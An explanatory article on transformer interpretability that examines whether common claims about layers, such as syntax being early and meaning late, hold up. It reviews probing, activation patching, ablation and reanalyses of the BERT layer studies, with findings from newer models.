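# Do common generalizations about what transformer layers do hold in new models?

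## What is being claimed when someone says a layer "does" something?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models, including the ones that run ChatGPT and Claude. It consists of a stack of layers that share one design but differ in the numbers they acquired during training. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has 12 layers, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, released in 2024, has 80. Nobody assigns each layer a function. Training adjusts all the layers at once so that the model predicts text better, and researchers in a field called interpretability then try to work out from the finished network what each part of the stack contributes.

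Research on transformer layers has produced a few rules of thumb, such as that early layers handle syntax, middle layers store facts, and the deepest layers hardly matter. Many of them come from work on GPT-2 or on BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanked-out words instead of continuing a text. Experiments can test whether the rules hold in newer models, but a sentence like "layer 10 does syntax" can mean at least four things, and each needs a different experiment.

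### How a transformer processes text

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A rare word such as "photoperiodism" may take several tokens. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it.

A layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block, or MLP. The attention block contains attention heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions it can access (only the current and earlier ones in GPT-2, the whole text in BERT) and copies over a weighted mixture of their information. Only the attention block moves information between positions. The MLP then processes each position's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to widen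 it, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore the original width.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write one layer of the design they study, which is also the usual one today, as four equations. Here hₗ is the residual stream going into layer l, and Norm rescales each vector to a standard size:

```
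aₗ   = Attentionₗ(Norm(hₗ))
ĥₗ   = hₗ + aₗ
mₗ   = MLPₗ(Norm(ĥₗ))
hₗ₊₁ = ĥₗ + mₗ
```

After the last layer, an output matrix converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

The plus signs mean that a layer only adds to the stream and never overwrites it, so the stream at any point equals the original token vector plus everything the layers below have written. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this as central because it lets researchers split the model's computation into separate contributions. Addition also makes layers hard to tell apart, because whatever layer 4 writes is normally still there at layer 10, unless some layer in between writes something that cancels it.

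### Readable there

On the weakest reading, "layer 10 does syntax" means that someone can recover syntactic information from the vectors at layer 10. The standard test is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from those vectors while the model stays fixed. A linear probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is one of the vectors and W and b are learned from labelled examples. If the probe scores well on sentences outside its training data, the vectors contain the information in some form.

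"In some form" hides a lot. A probe with enough capacity can learn the task on its own, using little more than the identity of each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave every distinct word a random tag out of 45 and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Such a control task has no grammar in it, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two recurrent layers, built before transformers took over:

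| Probe | ELMo layer | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 2 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

The two probes on layer 1 have almost the same accuracy. But the MLP probe memorises meaningless labels almost as well as it tags, so its accuracy of 97.3 is weak evidence about ELMo.

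The comparison between layers is a bigger problem for general rules about layers, because which layer "has" part of speech depends on the measure. With the linear probe, layer 1 scores 0.6 points higher than layer 2 on accuracy but 5.4 points lower on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to pick up in layer 1 because it is closer to the input, and that the probe relies on it.

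Selectivity has problems too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The measure relies on the false assumption that a representation cannot help predict random labels. It can help a little, because the labels depend on the word and the representation encodes the word.

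Researchers still use the idea anyway, and they now design the control around whichever shortcut they suspect a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which covers Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, addressed the possibility that probes relied on a state's position in a chain of written reasoning. One of its controls shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers under discussion beat that control. The average margin in AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, was 0.284 in the Llama model and 0.263 in the Qwen model.

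The logit lens is a popular readout that needs no training. It applies the model's own output matrix to a middle layer and shows which next token the model would predict if the stack ended there. However, Barez and colleagues explain that vectors in the middle of the stack may not be in the format the output matrix expects. A variant called the tuned lens learns a small correction for each layer. Both methods are still readouts, and a layer that seems unreadable may be one for which nobody has found the right lens.

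### Computed there

A stronger claim is that the model works out the syntax at layer 10. A probe at layer 10 alone cannot show this, because the information may have been present since layer 4. Researchers therefore train a probe at every layer and look for where the score rises.

Probe scores often rise with depth and then level off. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports probe scores for truthfulness, sentiment and a set of factual questions in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. From three eighths of the way up, the AUROC for each model and concept varied by at most 0.04 between layers. The "best layer" in such a curve means very little, and a paper that reports only the peak will make the property look far more localised than it is.

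A steep rise in probe accuracy at one layer is better evidence, but the layer may only have reformatted information that was already present in a form a linear probe could not decode. The rise may also come from a change in the probe's shortcuts between layers, as seems to have happened in ELMo.

### Used there

Information can also be present in the stream without affecting the model's output. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion from philosophy (Harding 2023) under which a pattern of activations represents something only if the system uses that information to perform its task. To test whether the system uses the information, an experimenter has to change it and check whether the output changes.

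One way to test whether a model uses a piece of information is to delete it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) starts with an ordinary probe, removes the directions it uses from each vector, and measures how well the model still predicts words. For a single direction w, the vector h becomes h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w. In one comparison, removing dependency labels (which word depends grammatically on which) lowered accuracy by 87.0 points, while removing named-entity labels lowered it by only 10.8. Some properties take up more directions than others, so the paper also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. It concluded that a high probe score does not entail that later parts of the network use the information.

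The more common method is activation patching, which swaps information instead of deleting it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart. If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls, that activation carries information about the landmark, and the model uses it. Repeating this for every layer shows which layers carry that information.

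The map depends on the choice of prompts. Patching in an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate where the model processes the prompt's language, and might not locate factual recall. The result also depends on whether the patch restores a behaviour or destroys it. If the answer requires two components, breaking either one ruins it, but repairing only one in an otherwise broken run doesn't restore it. If either component is enough, repairing one restores the answer, but breaking one doesn't ruin it. So a patch that restores a behaviour shows that an activation was sufficient, a patch that destroys it shows that the activation was necessary, and neither result implies the other.

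Patching results are also easy to misread as showing where something is computed. Patching the whole residual stream at layer 10 copies over everything the earlier layers have written to it. If the patch works, the relevant information passes through that point, but any of those layers could have produced it. Patching only the output of layer 10's attention or feed-forward block is more specific, but that output also depends on the earlier layers.

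*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) argues that experiments that patch one place at a time generally cannot show whether a head's effect would stay the same after a change to an earlier head. For example, if patching one head shifts an answer's score by 0.5, the shift might be different once the earlier head has changed. Explanations of whole circuits (sets of components that carry out a task together) tend to assume that the effect stays the same. The paper tests this assumption on one well-studied pair of heads in GPT-2 small. The effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, which is reassuring for that pair, though the paper treats the result as exploratory.

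### Needed there

The last reading is that the model fails at syntax without layer 10. Experimenters test this by ablation. They can replace a component's output with zeros or with its average over many texts, or skip a whole layer by setting hₗ₊₁ = hₗ and running the remaining layers.

If a model fails after a layer is ablated, the layer mattered for something, but it is much harder to say for what. To complete "The Colosseum is in", a model must keep track of the landmark, the language of the sentence and the fact that it is about a location. Damage to any of these can spoil the answer. Ablation also gives later layers input unlike any they received in training, so some of the damage may come from that mismatch rather than from the missing function.

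Ablation can make a layer seem dispensable even when it contributes substantially in the intact model. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) documents cases in which ablating one attention layer led another layer to compensate, even in models that were not trained with parts randomly switched off. Heimersheim and Nanda cite its estimate that this compensation replaces about 0.7 of the lost contribution. On that figure, a component that contributes 1.0 would appear to contribute only 0.3.

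### Layer 12 of how many?

A layer's position can be described by its number (absolute depth) or by its number divided by the total number of layers (relative depth). A rule that comes from a small model therefore makes two different predictions about a large one. If something happens at layer 4 of a 12-layer model, absolute depth predicts it at layer 4 of an 80-layer model, and relative depth predicts it at about layer 27. Anyone testing the rule should choose one measure before looking at the results, because otherwise a result near either layer could be counted as support.

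Most recent work uses relative depth, with some justification. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from each layer of a shallow Qwen model to each layer of a deeper, separately trained one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), the best layer for reading answer quality lay between 56% and 70% of the way up in all five models, which had 16 to 32 layers. Fractions are coarse in shallow models, since one layer out of 16 is about 6% of the depth.

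*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compares three models that handle several kinds of media. The best layer for reading a property with a probe was at 29%, 81% and 100% of the depth. The best layer for steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour, stayed between 48% and 74%. So "the layer for this property" can refer to two different layers in the same model, one for reading and one for steering, and only the steering layer was at all stable across the models.

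### The generalizations and how to judge them

Six rules about layers circulate widely. In the form people usually give them:

- Early layers process syntax and later layers process meaning.
- The first layers assemble tokens into words, and the last layers settle the next token.
- The model stores facts in the feed-forward blocks of its middle layers.
- The deeper layers are largely dispensable.
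- Reasoning happens in the later layers.
- The middle layers hold the most general representations and are the best place to probe and steer.

Researchers do make these claims. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* includes this sentence as background, with two citations: "Early layers process syntactic structure; later layers encode increasingly abstract semantic content." Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, calls a version of this hierarchy pervasive in descriptions of language models and notes that most of the layer-by-layer studies used older models, often BERT.

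The rule about first and last layers appears in *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), which describes early layers as grouping tokens by surface form and late layers as working on the next token. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) places the joining of word pieces in the first 6–30% of layers across twelve models. The position of this wide band depended on how a model encodes word order, not on model size. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) discusses the dispensability rule as the "Curse of Depth", the finding that many later layers contribute little to the final prediction.

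Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, combine two of the rules. They place factual associations in the lower-to-middle feed-forward blocks and multi-step and arithmetic computation in the upper layers, though they add that this does not imply a strict separation. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) instead places "reasoning layers" in the middle of the stack, with the top layers turning the result back into language. The claims that "reasoning happens late" and that "the deeper layers are dispensable" can both be true only if removing the deeper layers hurts reasoning but little else.

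The rules also affect how experiments are designed. *TrustMI* (2026) steers three models at a single layer, layer 13, which is about 40% of the way up. Its stated reasons are that intermediate layers are known to hold the most abstract representations and that steering works best there. If the rule is wrong for those models, the experiment will understate what steering can do.

The rules are also different kinds of claims. "Syntax early" is based largely on probes, so it is mainly a claim about what can be read from the activations of early layers. Calling a layer "dispensable" is a claim about what the model needs, which probes can't establish.

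A fair test of any of these claims uses a new model, meaning one that researchers did not use to form the claim. The claim *held* if the new model shows the pattern as stated. It *weakened* if the pattern survives only in a narrower form, for instance in one family of models, or for what a probe can read but not for what the model uses. It *failed* if the results contradict it. It is *untested* if nobody has run an adequate experiment on a new model. For example, finding syntax with a probe at layer 10 of a new model does not test the claim that the model computes syntax there.

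## Was "syntax early, meaning late" ever established for BERT?

The idea that early layers process syntax and later layers process meaning comes mostly from two 2019 papers that trained probes on BERT's layers, though one of them did not place syntax in the early layers. Other researchers later re-examined BERT, in part using the same published scores, and found much less support for that order than its popularity suggests.

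### Eight tasks and an average layer

Older language software often worked as a pipeline. One program tagged parts of speech, another parsed the sentence, and later programs worked out who did what to whom. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, tested whether BERT's layers follow the same order (NLP stands for natural language processing). They probed BERT-base, which has 12 layers, and BERT-large, which has 24, on eight tasks. In each task the probe receives the vectors for one or two stretches of text, called spans, and predicts a label:

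| Task | What the probe predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | The class of a word | "brand" is a noun |
| Constituents | The type of a phrase | "is a global brand" is a verb phrase |
| Dependencies | The grammatical link between two words | "atmosphere" is the subject in "atmosphere is always fun" |
| Entities | What kind of thing a name refers to | "Disney" is an organisation |
| Semantic roles | The part a phrase plays in an event | "Pierre Vinken" is the one who joins in "Pierre Vinken will join the board" |
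| Coreference | Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | "Disney" and a later "it" |
| Proto-roles | Properties of a participant in an event | Whoever endorses a strategy is aware of doing so |
| Relations | How two nouns relate | The pressure caused the burst |

They located each task in two ways. In the first, the probe sees a weighted mixture of all the layers and learns the weights along with the task. Layer 0 is the token's vector before the first layer, L is the number of layers, and a and γ are learned numbers:

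```
s = softmax(a)
mixed vector = γ · Σ s⁽ˡ⁾ h⁽ˡ⁾          (l = 0 … L)
centre of gravity = Σ l · s⁽ˡ⁾
```

A high centre of gravity means that the probe relied mostly on high layers.

The second method trains a series of probes. The first sees only layer 0, the next sees layers 0 and 1, and so on up the stack. The gain from each added layer then serves as a weight in an average:

```
Δ⁽ˡ⁾ = Score(l) − Score(l − 1)
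expected layer = Σ l · Δ⁽ˡ⁾ / Σ Δ⁽ˡ⁾    (l = 1 … L)
```

Suppose the probes for an invented four-layer model score 80 at layer 0 and then 90, 94, 94 and 95. The gains are 10, 4, 0 and 1, which add up to the total gain, 95 − 80 = 15. The expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 0 + 4 × 1) / 15, or about 1.5. The measure excludes the 80 points that the probe gets from the bare token vectors, so it describes only the part of a task that the layers improve. It also weights late gains heavily, so the single point gained at layer 4 contributes 4 of the 22 units in the numerator.

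Part of speech had the lowest expected layer, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Entities fit this order less neatly. Tenney and colleagues place them after parsing in one summary and omit them from another. Proto-roles and relations had no clear location, because the probes for them kept improving over most of the layers.

Tenney and colleagues noted that this order held on average, but that single sentences often broke it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes identified the role of "toronto" by layer 2 or 3, but changed its entity label from a place to an organisation only between layers 3 and 7. BERT seems to have revised the entity label, a simpler decision, after settling the more complex question of the word's role, which a strict pipeline could not do. Their evidence came only from BERT, so it could not show whether other models follow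 the same order.

### The other source put syntax in the middle

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, used a simpler method. They took BERT-base's vector for the marker that opens every input, which is meant to summarise the sentence, and trained a separate classifier on each layer for ten tasks. Two of the tasks concern the surface of the sentence, three its syntax and five its meaning. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

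| Task | Group | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 |
| Which word the sentence contains | Surface | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | Syntax | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | Syntax | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped? | Syntax | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 |
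| Tense | Meaning | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 |
| Subject singular or plural? | Meaning | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 |
| Object singular or plural? | Meaning | 76.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 |
| A noun or verb replaced? | Meaning | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 |
| Two joined clauses swapped? | Meaning | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 |

The paper placed surface information in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. The popular rule leaves out surface information and puts syntax in the early layers, which the table doesn't support. At layer 1, the classifier correctly tells whether words have been swapped 50.3% of the time, about what guessing would achieve.

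*Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model* (2020) also shifts the finding, but in the other direction, crediting the same paper with showing that higher layers are better for both syntax and meaning. The version with syntax in the middle has the most support from other work. *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) compared several ways of extracting syntax and found the middle layers the most syntactic in BERT, its multilingual version and GPT-2. In BERT-large, for example, layer 15 of 24 was the best for recovering a sentence's dependency tree.

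Some syntax does appear early. When Jawahar and colleagues clustered the vectors of short phrases, the clusters matched phrase types such as noun phrase and verb phrase best at layer 1. The match, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.38 there to 0.19 at layer 12. They also tested whether each layer's vector for a hidden verb shows if the verb should be singular or plural. With no misleading noun between subject and verb, layer 1 already scored 90.9, and the best layer, layer 8, reached 95.7. With one misleading noun in between, as in "the keys to the cabinet are", layer 1 scored 40.4 and layer 8 scored 75.7. With four such nouns, no layer scored above 50. The verb tests all involve the same grammatical rule and differ mainly in how far apart the subject and verb are and which words separate them.

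### Reanalysing the same scores

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested the findings of both 2019 papers statistically, which the originals had not done. For the ten tasks above, they used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two orderings put every pair in the same order and −1 if they reverse every pair. The τ between each task's best layer and its group (surface, then syntax, then meaning) was 0.596, but it dropped to 0.269 without the two surface tasks. When they gave each task its own layer, choosing the assignment with the highest combined accuracy, τ fell from 0.455 to 0.049.

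The table shows why. The syntactic tasks peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, and four of the five tasks about meaning peak at layers 6, 7, 9 and 9. The fifth, detecting a replaced noun or verb, peaks at the top. The peaks are also slight. Accuracy on tense, for example, varies by no more than 0.3 points from layer 6 to layer 11, and a different random start for the classifier could plausibly move a peak like that by several layers.

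The grouping of tasks is open to question, though. One of the paper's reviewers objected that tense and number are arguably matters of grammar, and Niu and colleagues agreed. If the three tense and number tasks move to the syntactic group, the six syntactic tasks peak at layers 6 to 9 and the two remaining tasks about meaning peak at layers 9 and 12. That looks much more like the claimed order, but the evidence about meaning then comes from only two tasks.

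For the eight tasks of Tenney and colleagues, the two measures of location give different results, even though both come from the same paper and the same model. Expected layer correlates very strongly with the pipeline order (0.933, p = 0.0005). Centre of gravity has a correlation of 0.319 with the same order (p = 0.44), and a correlation at least that large would arise by chance almost half the time. The results can differ because expected layer tracks where scores rise, while centre of gravity tracks which layers are most useful to the probe once it has all of them. But since only expected layer clearly shows the pipeline order, "BERT processes syntax first" is too general a description of the finding.

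Niu and colleagues also argue that expected layer doesn't separate the depth of a task's gains from their spread across layers. A task has an expected layer of 10 if its whole gain comes at layer 10, but also if half comes at layer 1 and half at layer 19, even though layer 10 then contributes nothing. If gains are equal in all 24 layers of BERT-large, the expected layer is 12.5. In the published results, tasks whose gains are spread more evenly tend to come later in the pipeline order (r = −0.869 between concentration and order). Every task's largest single gain comes in the first four layers, and for six of the eight tasks it comes in the first. Semantic tasks may therefore appear late only because improvement on them is more gradual.

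Their other complaint is that layer numbers are ordinal, like places in a race. The difference between first and second place need not equal the difference between tenth and eleventh, so an average of places may mean nothing. This isn't a problem if a layer number is only a count of the blocks a vector has passed through, since counts can be averaged. The complaint applies when people treat the number as a measure of how abstract or advanced the processing is, as the popular rule does.

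To avoid averaging layer numbers, Niu and colleagues ranked the layers by how much each one added and compared that ranking with depth. For all eight tasks, the gains tended to be smaller in higher layers. This tendency was strongest for part of speech (τ = 0.659) and weakest for relations (τ = 0.261). Across tasks, this measure still follows the pipeline order fairly closely (r = −0.793, p = 0.02), so the order does not depend entirely on averaging. Niu and colleagues instead dispute how the order is interpreted, because the same scores would arise if surface, syntactic and semantic information ran through the layers in parallel, with semantic information spread more evenly than the other two.

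Niu and colleagues then built their own probe, GridLoc, which learns to weight the tokens within each layer and then the layers themselves. GridLoc computes new weights for each sentence, whereas Tenney's mixing weights are the same for every sentence. They trained it on the ten tasks in BERT-base with 20 random seeds and recorded 30 rounds of training for each seed, which gave 600 results per task. Across these results, τ was 0.503 with the surface tasks and 0.134 without them.

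The preferred layer also varied from sentence to sentence. Its standard deviation ranged from 0.58 layers for tree depth to 2.36 for tense, and changing the seed could alter the whole distribution. The preferred token varied much less. For tense, the probe put its weight on the verb or its ending, and for subject number on the subject noun, usually in every layer. For tree depth, however, it favoured prepositions at layer 3.2 on average and nouns at layer 7.3, so part-of-speech information was useful at quite different depths. GridLoc's weights show that a task's "best layer" can be an average over sentences whose preferred layers differ considerably. They do not show which layers BERT itself relies on, because they come from a trained probe.

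*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) selected the neurons most useful for each linguistic task. In BERT, these neurons came from all the layers, while in the other models most of them came from a few layers. BERT's layers were apparently the least specialized of the models compared, so BERT is an odd source for a general rule about layers.

### Where the information first appears

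Most of these studies identify the layer where a probe scores best. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, instead measured what each layer adds to the one directly below it. They trained one probe on both layers together and another on the lower layer alone, then took the difference in accuracy. This comes closer to showing where the model computes something, though a gain may still come from reformatting information that the lower layer already contained.

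They tested seven BERT models, each trained on a different language, on two pairs of tasks with an obvious expected order. Finding a word's grammatical parent in the dependency tree should come before finding its grandparent. Tagging words with their usual part of speech should come before tagging words with an unusual one, such as "run" as a noun, because the unusual cases need context.

The first pair came out roughly as expected. On average, the first three layers supplied 67.1% of the total gain for parents and 61.5% for grandparents. The second pair came out opposite to what was expected, with layer 1 supplying 35.4% of the gain for unusual tags and 23.5% for usual ones. In English BERT, probe accuracy for parents peaks at layer 5 but the largest gain comes at layer 1, so the task's apparent location depends on which measure is used.

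The pattern also varied between models. Layer 1 accounted for 37.5% of the gain for parents in the English model, 8.7% in the German one and none in the Hebrew and Turkish ones. All seven models use the BERT design with 12 layers, but they differ in training data as well as language, so Kunz and Kuhlmann could not say what caused the differences. If the location of a simple grammatical relation varies this much among BERTs, a rule drawn from the English one was unreliable even for other BERTs.

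### Short spans and long spans

The tasks in the pipeline also differ in how much text they span. A part-of-speech label concerns one word, while "Disney" and the "it" that refers back to it may be twenty words apart. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, tested whether distance explains part of the tasks' order. They defined context length as the distance from the start of the first span to the end of the last one, and computed expected layers in BERT-base for seven of the eight tasks, leaving out part of speech.

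The expected layer for dependencies, semantic roles, coreference and relations rose as the test set included longer examples. Within each narrow range of lengths, dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities. But when all the dependency examples were long (nine tokens or more) and all the entity examples were short (three to five), dependencies had the higher expected layer.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose dependencies sit at layer 2 for short spans and layer 5 for long ones, and entities at layers 3 and 6. Dependencies come first in both cases. Now suppose that 90% of the dependency examples are long and 90% of the entity examples are short:

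| | Short spans | Long spans | Average over the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7 |
| Entities | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.3 |

The averages put entities first, by 1.4 layers, although nothing about the model has changed. Statisticians know this reversal as Simpson's paradox. (The example weights every sentence equally. The real measure also gives more weight to groups of sentences whose scores improve more, but it can reverse in the same way.)

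Slobodkin and colleagues also compared pairs of tasks after giving one task the length distribution of the other. For one pair, the gap between expected layers became more than 50 times larger, a change of 1.24 layers, because the original gap was close to zero. For another, it shrank by 86%, or 0.73 layers. By varying the mix of lengths separately for each task, they could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks, including one that puts relations before entities and both before coreference.

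The 196 rankings are about 4% of the 5,040 possible for seven tasks, so context length cannot produce just any order. Many of the 196 also need length distributions that no ordinary dataset would have. The result still undermines the inference from "this task has a later expected layer" to "BERT handles this kind of linguistic information later", because datasets for different tasks differ in their typical context lengths and Tenney and colleagues did not control for this difference.

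### How much of the pipeline survives

Supporters of the pipeline view can reasonably reply that nobody has overturned the 2019 measurements and that Slobodkin and colleagues reaffirmed them. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reviews several layer-by-layer studies of BERT and concludes that they tend to agree in broad outline. Context length is also arguably part of what makes a task semantic. In real text, coreference usually connects distant words, so a measurement on ordinary sentences describes what BERT ordinarily does. Equalizing the lengths of coreference links and dependencies could remove the difference that the pipeline view describes.

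This supports the order as a description of BERT on typical text. It gives less support to the claim that the order is about syntax and meaning, because explanations based on distance and on linguistic type predict different results in unusual cases. If distance is what matters, BERT should resolve a short-range question about meaning in earlier layers than a long-range question about grammar. The agreement results suggest that distance does matter, since the same grammatical rule needed deeper layers when other nouns came between subject and verb.

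The best recent evidence for a bottom-up order in BERT concerns only syntax. *Derivational Probing* (Someya, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to reconstruct dependency trees from BERT's word vectors. Each probe learns a matrix that maps these vectors into a space where the distance between two words should match the number of links between them in the tree. Joining the nearest words then gives a predicted tree. The paper computed expected layers separately for links inside small phrases, such as "a major stir", and for links between the main verb and its direct dependents. It used 50,000 single-clause Wikipedia sentences, 5,000 of them for testing, and repeated the training with five seeds.

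In both BERT-base and BERT-large, links to the main verb had the highest expected layer for all four sentence types tested. BERT appears to assemble small phrases first and then connect them to the verb. This comparison is cleaner than the original because every link comes from the same sentences and the same kind of probe. It still uses expected layer, which has the weaknesses described above. Links to the main verb also often span more words than links inside a phrase, so distance may explain this order as well. In GPT-2 small and medium, the two kinds of link emerged at about the same depth.

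Someya and colleagues also looked at whether the timing affects how well BERT handles agreement. BERT-base tended to fail when the links to the verb formed unusually early, and BERT-large when they formed unusually late. They suggest that this step has an optimal depth. But the evidence is weak, because BERT-base got only 16 of 1,000 sentences wrong and BERT-large only 17.

For BERT, the evidence supports a narrower claim. Sentence length and word identity are easiest to read in the lower layers, and the structure of the whole sentence is easiest to read around the middle. Relations between nearby words tend to become readable in earlier layers than relations between distant ones. The separation of syntax from meaning is much weaker, and depends on the measure, the lengths of the examples and which tasks count as semantic. It may also depend on the choice of vector. Jawahar and colleagues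 read one vector per sentence, while Tenney and colleagues read the vectors of particular words, and *Where meaning lives* (2026) raises the possibility that such choices create apparent differences between layers. All of these experiments read BERT's activations without altering them, so they show only where information is readable.

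## Does the order from syntax to meaning hold in newer language models?

Most current language models differ from BERT in ways that could plausibly change what each layer does. Most are decoders like GPT-2, which learn by predicting the next token and let each token draw only on the text before it. They are also trained on much more text. BERT was trained on roughly 12.6 billion tokens, while Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released in 2024, was trained on 18 trillion.

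Experiments on newer models support only parts of the rule. Grammar can be read from early layers, but often just as well from late ones. The meaning of a whole sentence is easiest to read from the middle layers, while the meaning of a single word can be easiest to read about as early as grammar is. This evidence again shows only what can be read from the layers, because none of the main studies changed a model's activations and then looked at what it wrote.

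### Base words and endings in 25 models

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) is the widest of these comparisons, covering 25 models with 12 to 48 layers, from BERT-base to Llama 3.1 8B. A model could group "walked" with "walk", which has the same base word, or with "jumped", which has the same grammatical form. At every layer, Li and Subramani trained one probe to predict the base word, or lexeme, and another to predict the inflection, such as past tense or plural. They used real sentences in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish, and ran 19 of the models on English.

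A linear probe could identify a word's inflection about equally well at every depth. Its accuracy stayed near 0.9 to 1.0 in English and around 0.8 to 0.9 in Turkish, the hardest language. Accuracy on the base word started between 0.8 and 1.0 in English and fell with depth in every family of models. The models that read whole sentences, BERT and DeBERTa, lost the most, and the larger decoders lost the least. In Turkish, base-word accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.25.

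Li and Subramani also measured selectivity, using random labels as Hewitt and Liang had done, and their measurements complicate the second result. Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection, so the accuracy of those probes reflected more than memorised words. For the base word, it was close to zero at all depths, and they conclude that surface correlations explain most of the high accuracy in early layers.

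The control doesn't suit this task well, though. A probe must recognise word forms to learn random labels, and it must do nearly the same to predict base words, since "walked" almost always belongs to "walk". A model that encoded word identity perfectly could therefore still have a selectivity near zero. Such a score does suggest that the probes gained little from any resemblance between "walk" and "walked". If selectivity stays near zero while accuracy falls with depth, accuracy on the random labels must be falling too, so the probes are losing their ability to recognise particular word forms.

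Some of the fall may reflect the difficulty of the task, since there are far more base words than inflections and rare words account for most of the errors, as Li and Subramani acknowledge. They also describe word identity as increasingly nonlinear in deeper layers, because an MLP probe recovers slightly more of it than a linear probe does. But the MLP probe was less selective, so part of its advantage came from memorisation.

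Word identity does not disappear either. In the middle layers, probes on the residual stream still identified the base word with an accuracy of about 0.6 to 0.9, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for probes on the attention outputs. We would expect this if the stream carries the word up from earlier layers while attention adds mostly other information. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* that shared words, rather than shared meaning, often influence how a model's representations are organised.

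High accuracy on inflection at layer 1 is weak evidence about when a model works out the structure of a sentence. An English past tense usually ends in "-ed", so a probe can often get the answer from the word itself. The high accuracy at the top layers is more informative, since a strict pipeline might be expected to drop such details after using them.

### Steering and compressed layers

Li and Subramani also measured how many independent directions the vectors vary along at each layer. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and EleutherAI's Pythia, this number drops sharply in the middle layers, where very few directions account for more than 90% of the variance, and recovers only in the last layers. In BERT, DeBERTa, Gemma, Llama and OLMo 2, it declines gradually. The sharp drop coincides with a few extremely large activations. Activations reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5 1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B.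 A few values that large can dominate the variance while the rest of the vector remains intact, which may be why probes still succeed in the middle layers.

Li and Subramani write in their abstract that steering becomes less effective in strongly compressed middle layers, but the results in their main text fit this claim poorly. To steer a word from "-ed" to "-ing", they took the difference between the average vectors for the two forms, scaled it, and added it to the vector for a word such as "jumped". This worked well in most models. They name one exception, DeBERTa-v3-Large, where steering suddenly weakened about 75% of the way up its layers, but that model compresses gradually.

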